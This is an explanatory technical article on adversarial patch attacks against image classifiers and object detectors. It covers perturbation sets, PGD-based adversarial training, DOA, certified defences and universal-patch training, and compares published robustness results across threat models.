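# Adversarial training against image patches and its limits against attacks that alter natural features

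## Threat models, patches and adversarial training

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image or physical object that an attacker fills with a pattern chosen to make a computer vision model err. The pattern is often printed on a visible sticker. People still recognise the object, but the model misidentifies it. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. Patch training is adversarial training on images that contain patches. An attacker may instead change a natural feature of the scene, such as makeup, shadow or lighting, within its normal range. These natural-feature attacks can defeat a model that has learned to withstand patches. The explanation starts with how researchers define what an attacker may do.

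In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers shaped like graffiti on a real stop sign. The neural network they attacked gave the wrong answer they had chosen in all of their laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Shadows can be Dangerous* that a triangle of shade in the right place makes road-sign models err on most test images. The stickers add strong new colours to a few spots, while the shadow adds no new pattern and only darkens what is already there.

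Both altered signs are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a model errs but a person would still judge them correctly. A stop sign repainted as a different sign is not an adversarial example, because the repainting changes the right answer instead of fooling the model.

### Threat models and perturbation sets

No model withstands every conceivable attack, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access (complete knowledge of the model) to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model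 as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could prove the defence wrong.

They also conclude that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model that the defence's designers stated. A shadow that fools a patch-trained model therefore does not refute the designers' claims, though it may still show that the defence is of limited use in practice.

For a single image x, the threat model's rules on permitted changes define a perturbation set S(x), which contains every altered version of x that the attacker may produce. Any such set specifies both where the image may change and, separately, what the change may look like.

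Most research on adversarial training has used the l-infinity set. Here the attacker may change every pixel, each by no more than a small amount epsilon (ε). If δ is the grid of changes, one entry for each colour value of each pixel, then

S(x) = { x + δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i }.

The attacker may change any pixel, but commonly by no more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. That is about 3% of the range, which a person will hardly notice. Carlini and colleagues call threat models of this type highly limited as descriptions of real attackers. They still defend using them because the definition is exact and a model that fails against these attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

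A patch attack reverses both answers. The formula needs a mask M, a grid of ones and zeros that marks the pixels an attack may change. Eykholt and colleagues used one to confine their changes to sticker-shaped areas of the sign. The patch set is

S(x) = { x + M·δ : M is a permitted mask and the result is a valid image },

where the dot means multiplication entry by entry. Wherever M is zero the original pixel survives. Wherever M is one, δ can be as large as the colour scale allows. The threat model limits the area of the mask and sometimes its shape or position. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write the same thing as a replacement, (1 − M)·x + M·p, in which p is the pattern on the patch. Setting δ = p − x turns one formula into the other.

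A shadow fits neither the patch nor the l-infinity threat model well. Zhong and colleagues also separate its location from its value. The location is a triangle cut off at the edge of the sign, so a shadow has a mask, as a patch does. The attacker has almost no freedom over the value, because the lightness of every pixel in the triangle is multiplied by the same factor and the two colour channels stay unchanged. That factor averaged 0.43 in a collection of real shadow photographs. At 0.43, a pixel with lightness 200 out of 255 drops to 86, a far larger change than an epsilon of 8 permits, so a typical shadow lies outside the usual l-infinity set.

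Whether a shadow counts as an allowed patch depends on its size. A patch may take any colours, including darker versions of those underneath, so a shadow small enough to fit within a permitted mask is formally an allowed patch. A shadow over half of a sign is too large if the masks cover only a twentieth of it.

### One round of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for model weights θ that give a low average loss L(θ, x, y), where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output for image x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this formula. In the notation above, their objective is

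min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximisation finds, for each image, the permitted alteration x′ with the highest loss. E, the expected value, is the average of these worst losses over the data. Training chooses the weights that make this average as small as possible.

For a neural network nobody can carry out that search exactly, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in S(x) and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows in which direction each pixel value should move to raise the loss. Every value moves one small step in its direction. The projection then brings the image back to the nearest point of S(x) if the step has left it, and the procedure repeats:

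xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign of the gradient of L at xᵗ ),

with α for the step size and Π for the projection. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Consider a pixel value that is 100 in the original photograph and may therefore lie between 92 and 108. Suppose it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. It goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. With a patch set and a fixed mask, the projection instead restores every pixel outside the mask and keeps those inside within valid colours.

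The second half of the round is an ordinary training step. The training program computes how the loss at x′ depends on the weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce it, using the correct label y. It then takes the next batch of images and attacks the updated model, because the worst alteration for the old weights is rarely the worst for the new ones. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

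Robustness depends heavily on how well the search is done. When the same researchers trained with a single large step instead of PGD, using the same perturbation set, their networks overfitted to the narrow range of images that one step can produce and showed no robustness against PGD. Training against PGD also failed for some small networks, which predicted one class for every image.

If training drives the inner maximum close to zero for an image x, no member of S(x) can fool the model. This guarantee is strong but covers only S(x), because the objective does not constrain the model's output on images outside that set.

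### Measuring attacks and defences

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without one. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for a network with ordinary training, and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Later models do better. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 98 models from a public catalogue, all tested on CIFAR-10 with the same l-infinity limit of 8. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, even though this is the best-studied perturbation set. On ordinary images, the 98 models are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than conventionally trained models of the same or a related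 design.

Papers on attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. Zhong and colleagues divide by all test images, so their success rate equals one minus robust accuracy. Other researchers divide by only the images that the model got right before the attack, so their rates measure something slightly different.

All of these measures suit an image classifier, which takes an image and returns one label. Many real systems need an object detector, which finds the objects in a wide scene, draws a box around each and labels it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) explains how to score a detector. The method divides the area that a predicted box shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do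 not overlap. AP50 counts a prediction as correct only if this ratio is at least one half. Average precision then summarises what share of the reported boxes are correct as the detector reports more of them, in order of decreasing confidence. Higher is better, so a successful attack lowers AP50.

Lu and colleagues ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt group's images and videos of stickered stop signs, and both found the signs about as well as they found untouched ones. The original attack had worked on a classifier that received cropped signs. A detector places its boxes less exactly and sees the sign at many sizes, which may disrupt the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to fool YOLO, but the US standards institute, NIST (2025), still describes detectors as the harder target because the attack has to succeed in several boxes of different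 scales at once.

Measured robustness also depends on which model the attack was optimised against. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the defended model itself, with full knowledge of the defence. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises against another model and uses the result on the defended one. Mądry and colleagues measured both with seven-step PGD. The defended network's accuracy was 50.0% against attacks built on the network itself, 64.2% against attacks built on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% against attacks built on a network without adversarial training. The last figure is close to the clean accuracy, so that test alone would make the network seem almost fully robust.

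Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited value. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their surroundings, likewise holds that testing a fixed alteration on a fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence. Transfer attacks, which are built on another model, still have one important use, which is to reveal adversarial examples that PGD misses. Some defences only spoil the gradients that PGD follows, so its search fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

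*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines that act in the world, points out that success rates have meaning only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. If stickers fool a model on 80% of images and shadows fool it on 60%, stickers are not necessarily the greater danger, because the two attackers may have had different freedom, knowledge and aims. Comparing a defended model with an undefended one under the same attack is informative.

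### The origin of the adversarial patch

Researchers had already altered small areas of images and printed adversarial eyeglass frames. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced a sticker that was not tied to any particular image. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a classifier labels a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When the sticker is placed beside the banana, the classifier's label changes to toaster, with 99% confidence. Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised the pattern over many photographs, positions and sizes, so an attacker could use it without knowing the scene in advance. They explained that a classifier must choose one label for a picture with several objects, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. Sharma and colleagues report that later work with smaller patches contradicted this explanation.

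Brown and colleagues did not expect the defences of the time to help against patches. Those defences were designed for small changes of up to 8 in a pixel's value, but a patch can turn a pixel inside the mask from black to white, a change of 255. Earlier work had also shown that models adversarially trained on handwritten digits failed when the changes were larger than those used in training.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this expectation. They attacked l-infinity-trained models with stickers on stop signs and patterned eyeglass frames on faces. Against the stronger attacks, even the best of these models stayed below 50% accuracy on the signs and below 40% on the faces. The models held up much better against the kind of attack they had trained on, and one face recogniser kept 73.6% accuracy under a 20-step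 l-infinity attack with ε = 8. The training had therefore worked on these data, but for a perturbation set that did not match the sticker and eyeglass attacks. Wu and colleagues then trained models on adversarial rectangles instead.

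## How a model is trained to withstand patches

In 2019, Wu and colleagues presented Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) as the first generic defence that worked against physical attacks on image classifiers. Several groups have since retested it. DOA keeps the training objective of Mądry and colleagues but changes the perturbation set. The model trains against one small rectangle, which may contain any colours, instead of faint noise over the whole image.

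### Why a rectangle

A road-sign classifier trained on the exact stickers that fooled it might fail again when someone moves a sticker. Wu and colleagues wanted a single training attack that could stand in for many real ones, so they looked for what the best-known physical attacks have in common. An attacker can carry out these attacks on real objects. They make modern networks err, and they arouse little suspicion because they alter only a small part of the object in a way that looks like ordinary wear or clutter. Stickers on a sign and patterned eyeglass frames on a face are both small occlusions with an adversarial pattern, and a rectangle is about the simplest occlusion.

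In the notation for patch sets, the permitted masks M are all placements of a rectangle of fixed width and height, and the pixels inside can take any colour. For faces, one version of the rectangle measured 100 by 50 pixels, which covers about 10% of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

This perturbation set does not contain the attacks that motivated it. Eyeglass frames have a curved outline that runs across the face, and the attack on stop signs uses several stickers too far apart to fit inside one small rectangle. Even solving the inner maximisation perfectly would therefore not guarantee protection against eyeglasses or groups of stickers, so any such protection has to be tested by experiment.

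### Finding the worst rectangle

The attacker must now choose the position of the rectangle and the pattern inside it. PGD works well for the pattern, but the gradient does not directly show what would happen if the whole rectangle moved. DOA therefore chooses the position first and then the pattern.

To find the position, the training program fills the rectangle with plain grey, places it on the image, computes the loss, and repeats this at every possible location. It keeps the location with the highest loss:

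M* = the mask M that maximises L(θ, (1 − M)·x + M·grey, y).

A grey rectangle has no pattern, so this loss mostly reflects how much the model depends on the pixels underneath. The search is simple but slow. A 100 by 50 pixel rectangle fits into a 224 by 224 image at 21,875 positions (125 horizontal by 175 vertical offsets), and the model has to process the image once for each. Moving the rectangle ten pixels at a time would still leave 234 positions per image in every round of training.

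Wu and colleagues also describe a search that needs less computation. It computes the gradient once to estimate how much a small change in each pixel would change the loss. It then shortlists a fixed number C of rectangles where this effect is largest, and tries the grey rectangle only there. These trials are still needed because the gradient describes tiny changes, so it only roughly predicts the effect of painting a whole area grey.

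Once the program has a position, it fixes the mask and runs PGD on the pixels inside it, with a limit of 255, which is no limit beyond the colour scale itself:

p* = the pattern p that maximises L(θ, (1 − M*)·x + M*·p, y).

The rest of the round is the same as in any adversarial training. DOA fine-tunes a model that has completed ordinary training, so the network can recognise faces or signs before it is trained on images with rectangles.

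Splitting the search saves much computation, but it can miss the worst case. Suppose a grey rectangle over a driver's mouth gives a loss of 2.0 and one over the forehead gives 1.5. DOA then optimizes a pattern only over the mouth, where the best one might raise the loss to 2.5, even if a pattern on the forehead could raise it to 4.0. The loss that DOA finds therefore cannot exceed the true inner maximum and may be well below it.

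Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, regard DOA as the closest method to their own but cite this separation as a difference. Their attack adjusts position and pattern together. After each step on the pattern, it tries shifting the patch a few pixels up, down, left and right, and makes whichever move raises the loss most. This requires four extra evaluations per step, or one in a version that tries a single random direction. The patch may not enter the central 10 by 10 pixels of the image, because it could hide the object the model is supposed to recognise and so would not produce a fair adversarial example.

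Rao and colleagues also make each training batch half clean and half patched images. Their models did not lose accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with the full position search misclassified 8.8% of clean test images, against 9.7% for an ordinary model, and on German traffic signs both misclassified 2.7%. Training against l-infinity noise usually does reduce accuracy on clean images, so patch training appears to sacrifice less, at least on these small images.

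### Results on signs and faces

The main test of DOA on road signs used the stop-sign sticker attack developed by Eykholt and colleagues. Wu and colleagues ran the attack for up to 1,000 iterations and compared four models. The undefended model classified 25% of the attacked signs correctly. Adversarial training against l-infinity noise raised this to 42.5%. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer, reached 62.5%, and DOA reached 90.5%.

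The comparison between DOA and l-infinity training is the most informative of these. Both use adversarial training with PGD and differ mainly in the perturbation set, which suggests that most of the 48-point gap comes from training on the right kind of change. The DOA model was trained only on single rectangles, not on the sticker layout.

On faces, DOA also did much better against adversarial eyeglass frames than l-infinity training or randomized smoothing did. A retest in *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition systems, supports this result. When the attacker knew everything about an undefended network called VGGFace, stickers fooled it on 98% of images and eyeglass frames on 99%. After retraining with DOA, the network stayed more than 70% accurate against both, but patterned face masks still defeated it.

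Wu and colleagues also found that the protection carried over to masks of other shapes and to attacks that change a limited number of pixels scattered across the image. The scattered pixels are the more surprising case because they do not form an occlusion. A model that had only learned to spot rectangular edges would have gained nothing against them. Like the training rectangles, these attacks change few pixels, each by a large amount, and leave most of the image intact.

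### Stronger searches and independent retests

All of these accuracies depend on how well the attacker searched. Rao and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, using 8-by-8-pixel patches on 32-by-32-pixel images. They attacked four models with patches at random positions and increased the number of iterations allowed for optimizing the pattern.

| Training in the test by Rao and colleagues | Errors after 10 iterations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
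|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Patches with random content | 54.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Adversarial patches, fixed position | 31.2% | 43.3% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial patches, random position | 16.4% | 18.1% | 57.2% |

Training on patches with random content is a form of data augmentation, with no attacker involved. It seems to help against attacks that run for only a few iterations, but the benefit almost disappears at 100 iterations. Training on partly covered images is not enough to make a model robust without the inner maximisation, which supplies patterns that exploit the model's current weaknesses.

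In the bottom row, the error barely changes between 10 and 100 iterations but triples by 1,000, so a test that stops at 100 can overstate a model's robustness. Using 30 random restarts instead of 3 also raises the error at 100 iterations, from 18.1% to 33.0%. The 90.5% that DOA achieved on stop signs is more reliable because it was measured against a 1,000-iteration attack, though the sticker mask in that test stayed in one place.

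A defence may also work only by spoiling the gradients that attackers follow. *RADAP* (2023), a paper on defending face recognition, lists JPEG compression and smoothing sharp image regions among early patch defences that are vulnerable once an attacker knows about them. According to the same paper, DOA does not have this weakness. That makes sense, because a DOA model is an ordinary network with different weights and has no filter in front of it for an attacker to work around.

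*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for DOA, which it used as a baseline for a system that moves its camera to get a better view. On faces, with patches covering 8% of the image, white-box attacks fooled the DOA model 67% to 97% of the time, compared with 89% to 100% for the undefended model. DOA therefore helped very little, and it reduced accuracy on clean images from 88.86% to 79.55%.

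These numbers are hard to reconcile with the original results, but both the training and the task were different. Yang and colleagues ran the inner search for ten steps of size 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value could move at most 20 levels from where it started. Patches in a real attack can use the whole range. Mądry and colleagues had already found that a poor search during training can leave a model with no robustness to attacks found by a better search. As for the task, this face model compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, whereas DOA was designed for a classifier that picks a name from a fixed list.

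The weak search may not be the whole explanation, because the same group got much better results with DOA on three-dimensional objects after adapting its settings to that task. White-box attacks there succeeded only about 7% of the time, compared with 94% to 100% on the undefended model. An adaptive attack then raised the success rate to 59.75%, most likely because it searched better, since DOA has no extra component to bypass. Object detectors show a related problem. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), detectors trained on successive generations of patches recovered only part of their performance against still newer patches.

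### Proofs of robustness to patches

Even a thorough test can miss attacks that would succeed. Wu and colleagues left open whether anyone could prove robustness to occlusions of this kind. A certified defence provides such a proof for every patch up to a stated size, whatever its pattern.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies an existing certified defence, PatchCleanser, to German road signs. PatchCleanser blacks out parts of the image before passing it to the classifier. It uses 36 overlapping squares in a six-by-six grid, large enough that any permitted patch lies completely under at least one. To certify a clean image, it blacks out each square and each pair of squares in turn, 666 combinations in all, and checks that the classifier gives the correct label every time.

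This amounts to a proof because one of the squares, A, completely hides any patch an attacker adds to a certified image. The masked image is then the same as it would be without the patch, so the classifier answers correctly, and it still does when any other square is added. If the patch remains visible under a different square, B, and the classifier answers wrongly, adding A hides the patch and corrects the answer. When the squares disagree, PatchCleanser accepts a minority answer only if it does not change when any other square is added. A wrong answer fails this test because it changes when A is added.

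With a normally trained ResNet-50, a large network, the defence initially certified only 4.8% of traffic-sign test images. A square big enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits of a speed limit, making a 30 sign and an 80 sign look the same. With a smaller network, the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit images. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own squares, favouring squares near the centre. The certified share for ResNet-50 rose to 60.0%, while its accuracy on clean images with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

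The program averages the loss over random masks instead of searching for the worst one, so the training involves no attacker. Random occlusion helped Rao and colleagues very little, but their classifier's input still contained the adversarial pattern. Here the defence removes the pattern first, and the classifier only has to handle an image with that region missing.

The 60.0% figure is a guarantee against any single square patch covering 2.4% of the image. It is not comparable with DOA's 90.5% on stop signs, which was measured against a particular attack. Saxena and colleagues also measured 85.7% accuracy under actual adversarial patches, but they optimised those patches against the classifier without its defence, so 60.0% is the safer figure to use for an attacker who knows about the defence.

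### Larger patches and changes to every pixel

DOA has no such guarantee, and the experiments that established its strengths also revealed limits, one of which is patch size. Wu and colleagues trained a face model on the 100 by 50 rectangle, using the exhaustive search, and then attacked it with patches of increasing size. The model was 97.83% accurate against patches covering 10% of the image, about the size it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 81.24% at 20% coverage and 24.19% at 25%.

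So the protection extended well beyond the training set, then collapsed within a small further increase. Some of that drop may have come from the patch hiding the face rather than from its adversarial pattern, because a patch over a quarter of the picture can cover much of a face. Testing a blank patch of the same size would separate the two effects. The high figures also call for some caution because, as Rao and colleagues note, the DOA experiments with adversarial patches used universal ones, in which a single pattern has to work on many images. A pattern made for one image is a stronger attack.

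DOA also did little to protect face models against attacks that alter the whole image. When Wu and colleagues added l-infinity noise of at most 4 levels per pixel value, their DOA models classified between 0.43% and 3.40% of images correctly. The undefended model scored 1.70%, so some DOA models did slightly worse than it. Noise this faint can be defended against, since l-infinity training had protected a face model fairly well at twice the limit.

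Wu and colleagues explain the failure by noting that DOA prepares a model for a strong change in one small region, while l-infinity noise makes a weak change across the whole image. A made-up classifier shows how a model can ignore a wildly coloured rectangle and still be fooled by noise that a person can hardly see.

A simplified classifier might divide a picture of a stop sign into ten regions, score each one between −1 and +1, and output "stop sign" if the total is above zero. On the clean picture every region scores +1, for a total of 10. An attacker who controls one region can lower its score only to −1, whatever colours the patch contains, so the total is still 8 and the classification is correct. Suppose faint noise can lower a region's score from +1 to −0.2. This would be harmless in a single region, but l-infinity noise affects all ten at once and lowers the total to −2.

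This classifier withstands patches because no region has much influence on the result. It doesn't need to be stable inside each region, and training on patches wouldn't necessarily make it so. Once the network labels every patched image correctly with a low loss, further training changes it little. A real network is far more complicated than ten scores and a sum, and nobody has shown that DOA models work this way internally. But the example shows that resistance to large local changes and resistance to small global ones are separate properties.

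Resistance to patches and resistance to noise can still occur together. On traffic signs under l-infinity noise, the undefended model classified 61.58% of images correctly, and the DOA models classified between 76.57% and 79.52% correctly, a gain of 15 to 18 percentage points, even though their training never included such noise. A network can also learn to resist patches by reacting less sharply to the pixels within each region, which would help against noise too. This may have happened with the signs, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to confirm it. The sign classifier also had an easier starting point, because it kept most of its accuracy under noise even without a defence, while the undefended face model kept almost none.

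## How far protection carries from one kind of patch to another

The word "patch" covers many different perturbation sets. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects 94 types of patch, made with 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors. Some are plain circles or squares, and others look like dogs or cartoons. Patches also differ in position, size and material. An attacker who prints on glossy paper can choose every pixel, while coarse cloth only allows larger blocks of colour. Some attackers can design a new patch for every image, and others need one pattern that works on many.

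A model that withstands one set of patches also withstands any smaller set within it. For example, a model that withstands patches at every position also withstands them in the top left corner, but one that withstands them in the corner may fail when the patch is elsewhere. Protection may still carry over when neither set contains the other, as when DOA's training on rectangles also protected against stickers on stop signs.

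### Position

In 2020, Rao and colleagues measured how much the position of the training patches matters. They trained some models with patches at one fixed spot near the top left corner, some with patches at random positions, and some with patches placed by their position search. All patches covered 6.25% of the image. The table gives robust accuracy when the attacker had to use the same corner and when it could search for a position. An image counts as correct only if the model withstood all 33 attempts on it.

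| Training | CIFAR-10, corner | CIFAR-10, searched | Traffic signs, corner | Traffic signs, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 1.2% |
| Patches with random content | 5.5% | 0.1% | 93.3% | 20.1% |
| Adversarial, fixed corner | 36.6% | 14.9% | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial, random position | 49.0% | 36.7% | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial, searched position | 72.1% | 54.9% | 96.7% | 89.4% |

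On traffic signs, the model trained with the patch in one corner was almost perfect against patches there but nearly useless against patches elsewhere. Against moving patches, it did worse than the model trained on random colours. The ordinary model was still 87.5% accurate with the patch in that corner, probably because the corner of a sign photograph shows little of the sign. Training at a spot where attacks are weak gives a model little to learn from.

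Searching for the position gave the best results in the table, but it needs extra passes through the network at every step. Rao and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at an equal 50 passes per image. On CIFAR-10, random positions with 50 steps on the pattern gave 64.3% accuracy against the searching attacker, while the full position search, which had passes left for only 10 steps on the pattern, gave 43.5%. On traffic signs, the one-direction search, which needs fewer passes than the full search, did best at 89.6%. Varying the position clearly helps, but searching for the worst position can give worse results than random positions if it leaves too little computation for the pattern.

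*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) addressed a related weakness in DOA, which searches for a patch's position and pattern separately. Its attack, GDPA, uses a second neural network to generate both together from an image. On an undefended face recogniser, with patches covering 2% of the image, GDPA succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for DOA's exhaustive search. At 10% coverage both succeeded more than 99% of the time, and on traffic signs they were within about three percentage points of each other at every patch size. Searching separately therefore seems to miss strong attacks mainly for small patches on face images.

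### One pattern for many images

The patches in these experiments were made for one image at a time. A printed patch usually has to work in many scenes, so a real attacker is more likely to need a universal patch. If xₚ is the image x with the pattern p pasted onto it, training against universal patches means solving

min over θ of max over p of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, xₚ, y) ].

In ordinary patch training the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a new p for every image. Here the maximum is outside, so the attacker must use the same p for all images. Suppose one pattern gives a loss of 4 on a photograph of a cat and 0 on a photograph of a dog, and another pattern does the reverse. The attacker gets an average loss of 4 by choosing the better pattern for each photograph, but only 2 by using either pattern on both.

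A universal patch is also an allowed patch for each image, so a model that withstands all tailored patches must also withstand universal ones. The results of Rao and colleagues fit this. Universal patches aimed at one particular wrong answer reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model to 25.2% accuracy, but the model trained with the full position search kept 90.9%, almost the same as on clean images. However, a model could withstand every universal patch and still fail against a tailored one.

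Training directly against universal patches takes a lot of computation, because the attacker needs many images to find one good pattern and the best pattern changes whenever the model's weights change. An earlier method, universal adversarial training (UAT), saves computation by keeping a single pattern and improving it by one step per batch. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) instead used a library of 1,000 patterns. Each began as a shrunken training photograph and had its own target class and step size, so that the patterns would not all exploit the same weakness.

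For each training image, meta adversarial training (MAT) draws five patterns from the library, tries each at a random position and keeps the one with the highest loss. It improves this pattern with five gradient steps towards the target class and trains the model on the patched image with its correct label. It then moves the stored pattern a quarter of the way towards the improved one. A pattern that has worked before is a good starting point because the model changes only slightly from one round to the next.

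Metzen and colleagues tested MAT on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, with patches covering about 14% of the image. They attacked every model with universal patches for 2,500 steps. Some patches started as random noise and others as real photographs, and another attack used a filter to remove all fine detail from the pattern. The last column also accounts for patches that had worked earlier in the model's training.

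| Training | Clean | Noise start | Photograph start | No fine detail | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Tailored patches | 57% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| UAT, one stored pattern | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% | 9% |
| MAT, library started from noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 26% | 23% |
| MAT, library started from photographs | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 53% |

A model trained with UAT looks fairly robust against patches that start as noise, but its accuracy falls to 9% when the patches start as photographs. Both attacks can use any colours in the same area, so they share a perturbation set and differ only in where the search starts. UAT had trained the model on a small part of that set, and the attack that starts from noise happened to search much the same part. The first version of MAT, whose library started from noise, had a milder form of the same problem.

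The model trained on tailored patches had a worst-case accuracy of only 6% against universal patches, which is harder to explain. A model that withstands tailored patches should also withstand universal ones, as the model of Rao and colleagues did. This one was most likely never robust to tailored patches either. Its training attack started from noise and took only five steps, often very small ones, while Rao and colleagues used 25. The larger patches and the greater number of classes may also have made the task harder.

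MAT also helped protect a traffic-light detector. A patch covering 0.45% of the image, placed where it hid no traffic light, reduced an ordinary detector's average precision from 0.41 to 0.09, mostly by making it report lights that did not exist. A detector trained with UAT kept an average precision of 0.26, and one trained with MAT, using a library started from photographs, kept 0.38. These figures are not AP50, because Metzen and colleagues counted a box as correct with an overlap of only 0.1.

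### New patches from the same attack

MAT keeps adjusting its patches while the model learns. Making a collection of patches in advance and training on it takes less computation. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) tried this in *IPG* with Incremental Patch Generation, which optimises patches on small random groups of images instead of a whole dataset. It produced 25 patches in about 113 hours, while the conventional method took 49 hours to make one. They pasted 50 such patches onto training images for YOLOv5, an object detector, and mixed these with an equal number of clean images.

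With the patches present, the detector missed 62.1% of the objects before this training and 16.2% afterwards. But when Lee and colleagues ran their attack again on the retrained detector, the new patches caused it to miss 58.8%. The training therefore gave almost no protection against new patches made by the same method.

The detector seems mainly to have learned the 50 patterns it had seen, although Lee and colleagues interpret the small drop in the attack's success rate, from 62.1% to 58.8%, as a gain in the model's inherent robustness. Even the result on familiar patches may be too favourable. The retrained detector's average precision, on a stricter measure than AP50, was 0.755 on images with those patches and only 0.468 on clean images. Patches should not make objects easier to find, so the two tests probably used different images. The success rates also include objects that the detector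 would have missed anyway. Before retraining, patches of random noise had a success rate of 52.5%, so the adversarial pattern added less than ten percentage points.

*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on face recognition that chooses a patch's position and pattern together. The attack uses only the target model's answers to a few dozen submitted images or fewer, and the patch is not allowed to cover the eyes, nose or mouth. The paper reports that position and pattern depend strongly on each other, and that a pattern designed for one part of the face usually worked only near that part.

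They then retrained three face recognisers on adversarial examples and attacked them again. GDPA's success rate fell from 100% to 51.5% on FaceNet, from 88.2% to 13.3% on ArcFace50 and from 73.3% to 11.7% on CosFace50. The success rates of their own attack were 94.0% on FaceNet, 72.7% on ArcFace50 and 59.7% on CosFace50, all within three percentage points of the rates before retraining.

The meaning of this result depends on which attack supplied the training examples. The paper says that GDPA's examples were in the training set, but not clearly whether examples from the new attack were too. If the models trained only on GDPA, they failed against patches in unfamiliar places. Wei and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, since GDPA usually covers the eyes, nose or mouth, which their attack has to avoid. The failure would then resemble that of Rao and colleagues' model that had trained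 on only one corner. But if each attack supplied the training examples for its own test, the models failed against the same attack they had trained on. That would mean that the training had searched the perturbation set incompletely, as with Lee and colleagues, and the result would not be evidence about a different threat model.

### Unfamiliar content

Patches can also differ in appearance. Zheng and colleagues studied this with defences that find patches in an image and usually remove them. One, Ad-YOLO, is close to patch training because its developers alternate between improving the patches and training the detector to recognise them. It raised the AP50 for people by 19.7 and 23.5 points against two common types of noisy-looking patch, but by only 2.0 and 0.9 points against two types designed to look natural.

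Without any defence, the natural-looking patches were weaker than the noisy ones, leaving the detectors with an AP50 above 71 compared with 34 to 37, so there was less damage to repair. Still, a defence called PAD gained 9.7 and 13.4 points against them, so improvement was possible. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the defences fail against natural-looking patches because these are unlike the patches they were built for. They found a large difference in overall image statistics but little difference in fine detail, although many researchers had assumed that natural-looking patches escape defences because they contain less fine detail.

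More varied training data helped some defences more than others. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their large collection and tested them on two types of patch left out of the training data, one designed for a cloak and one for a T-shirt. With SAC, a defence that outlines patches and removes them, AP50 on the cloak patches rose from 4.2 to 71.3. Ad-YOLO improved much less, from 18.3 to 22.4 on the cloak patches and from 8.2 to 37.5 on the T-shirt patches.

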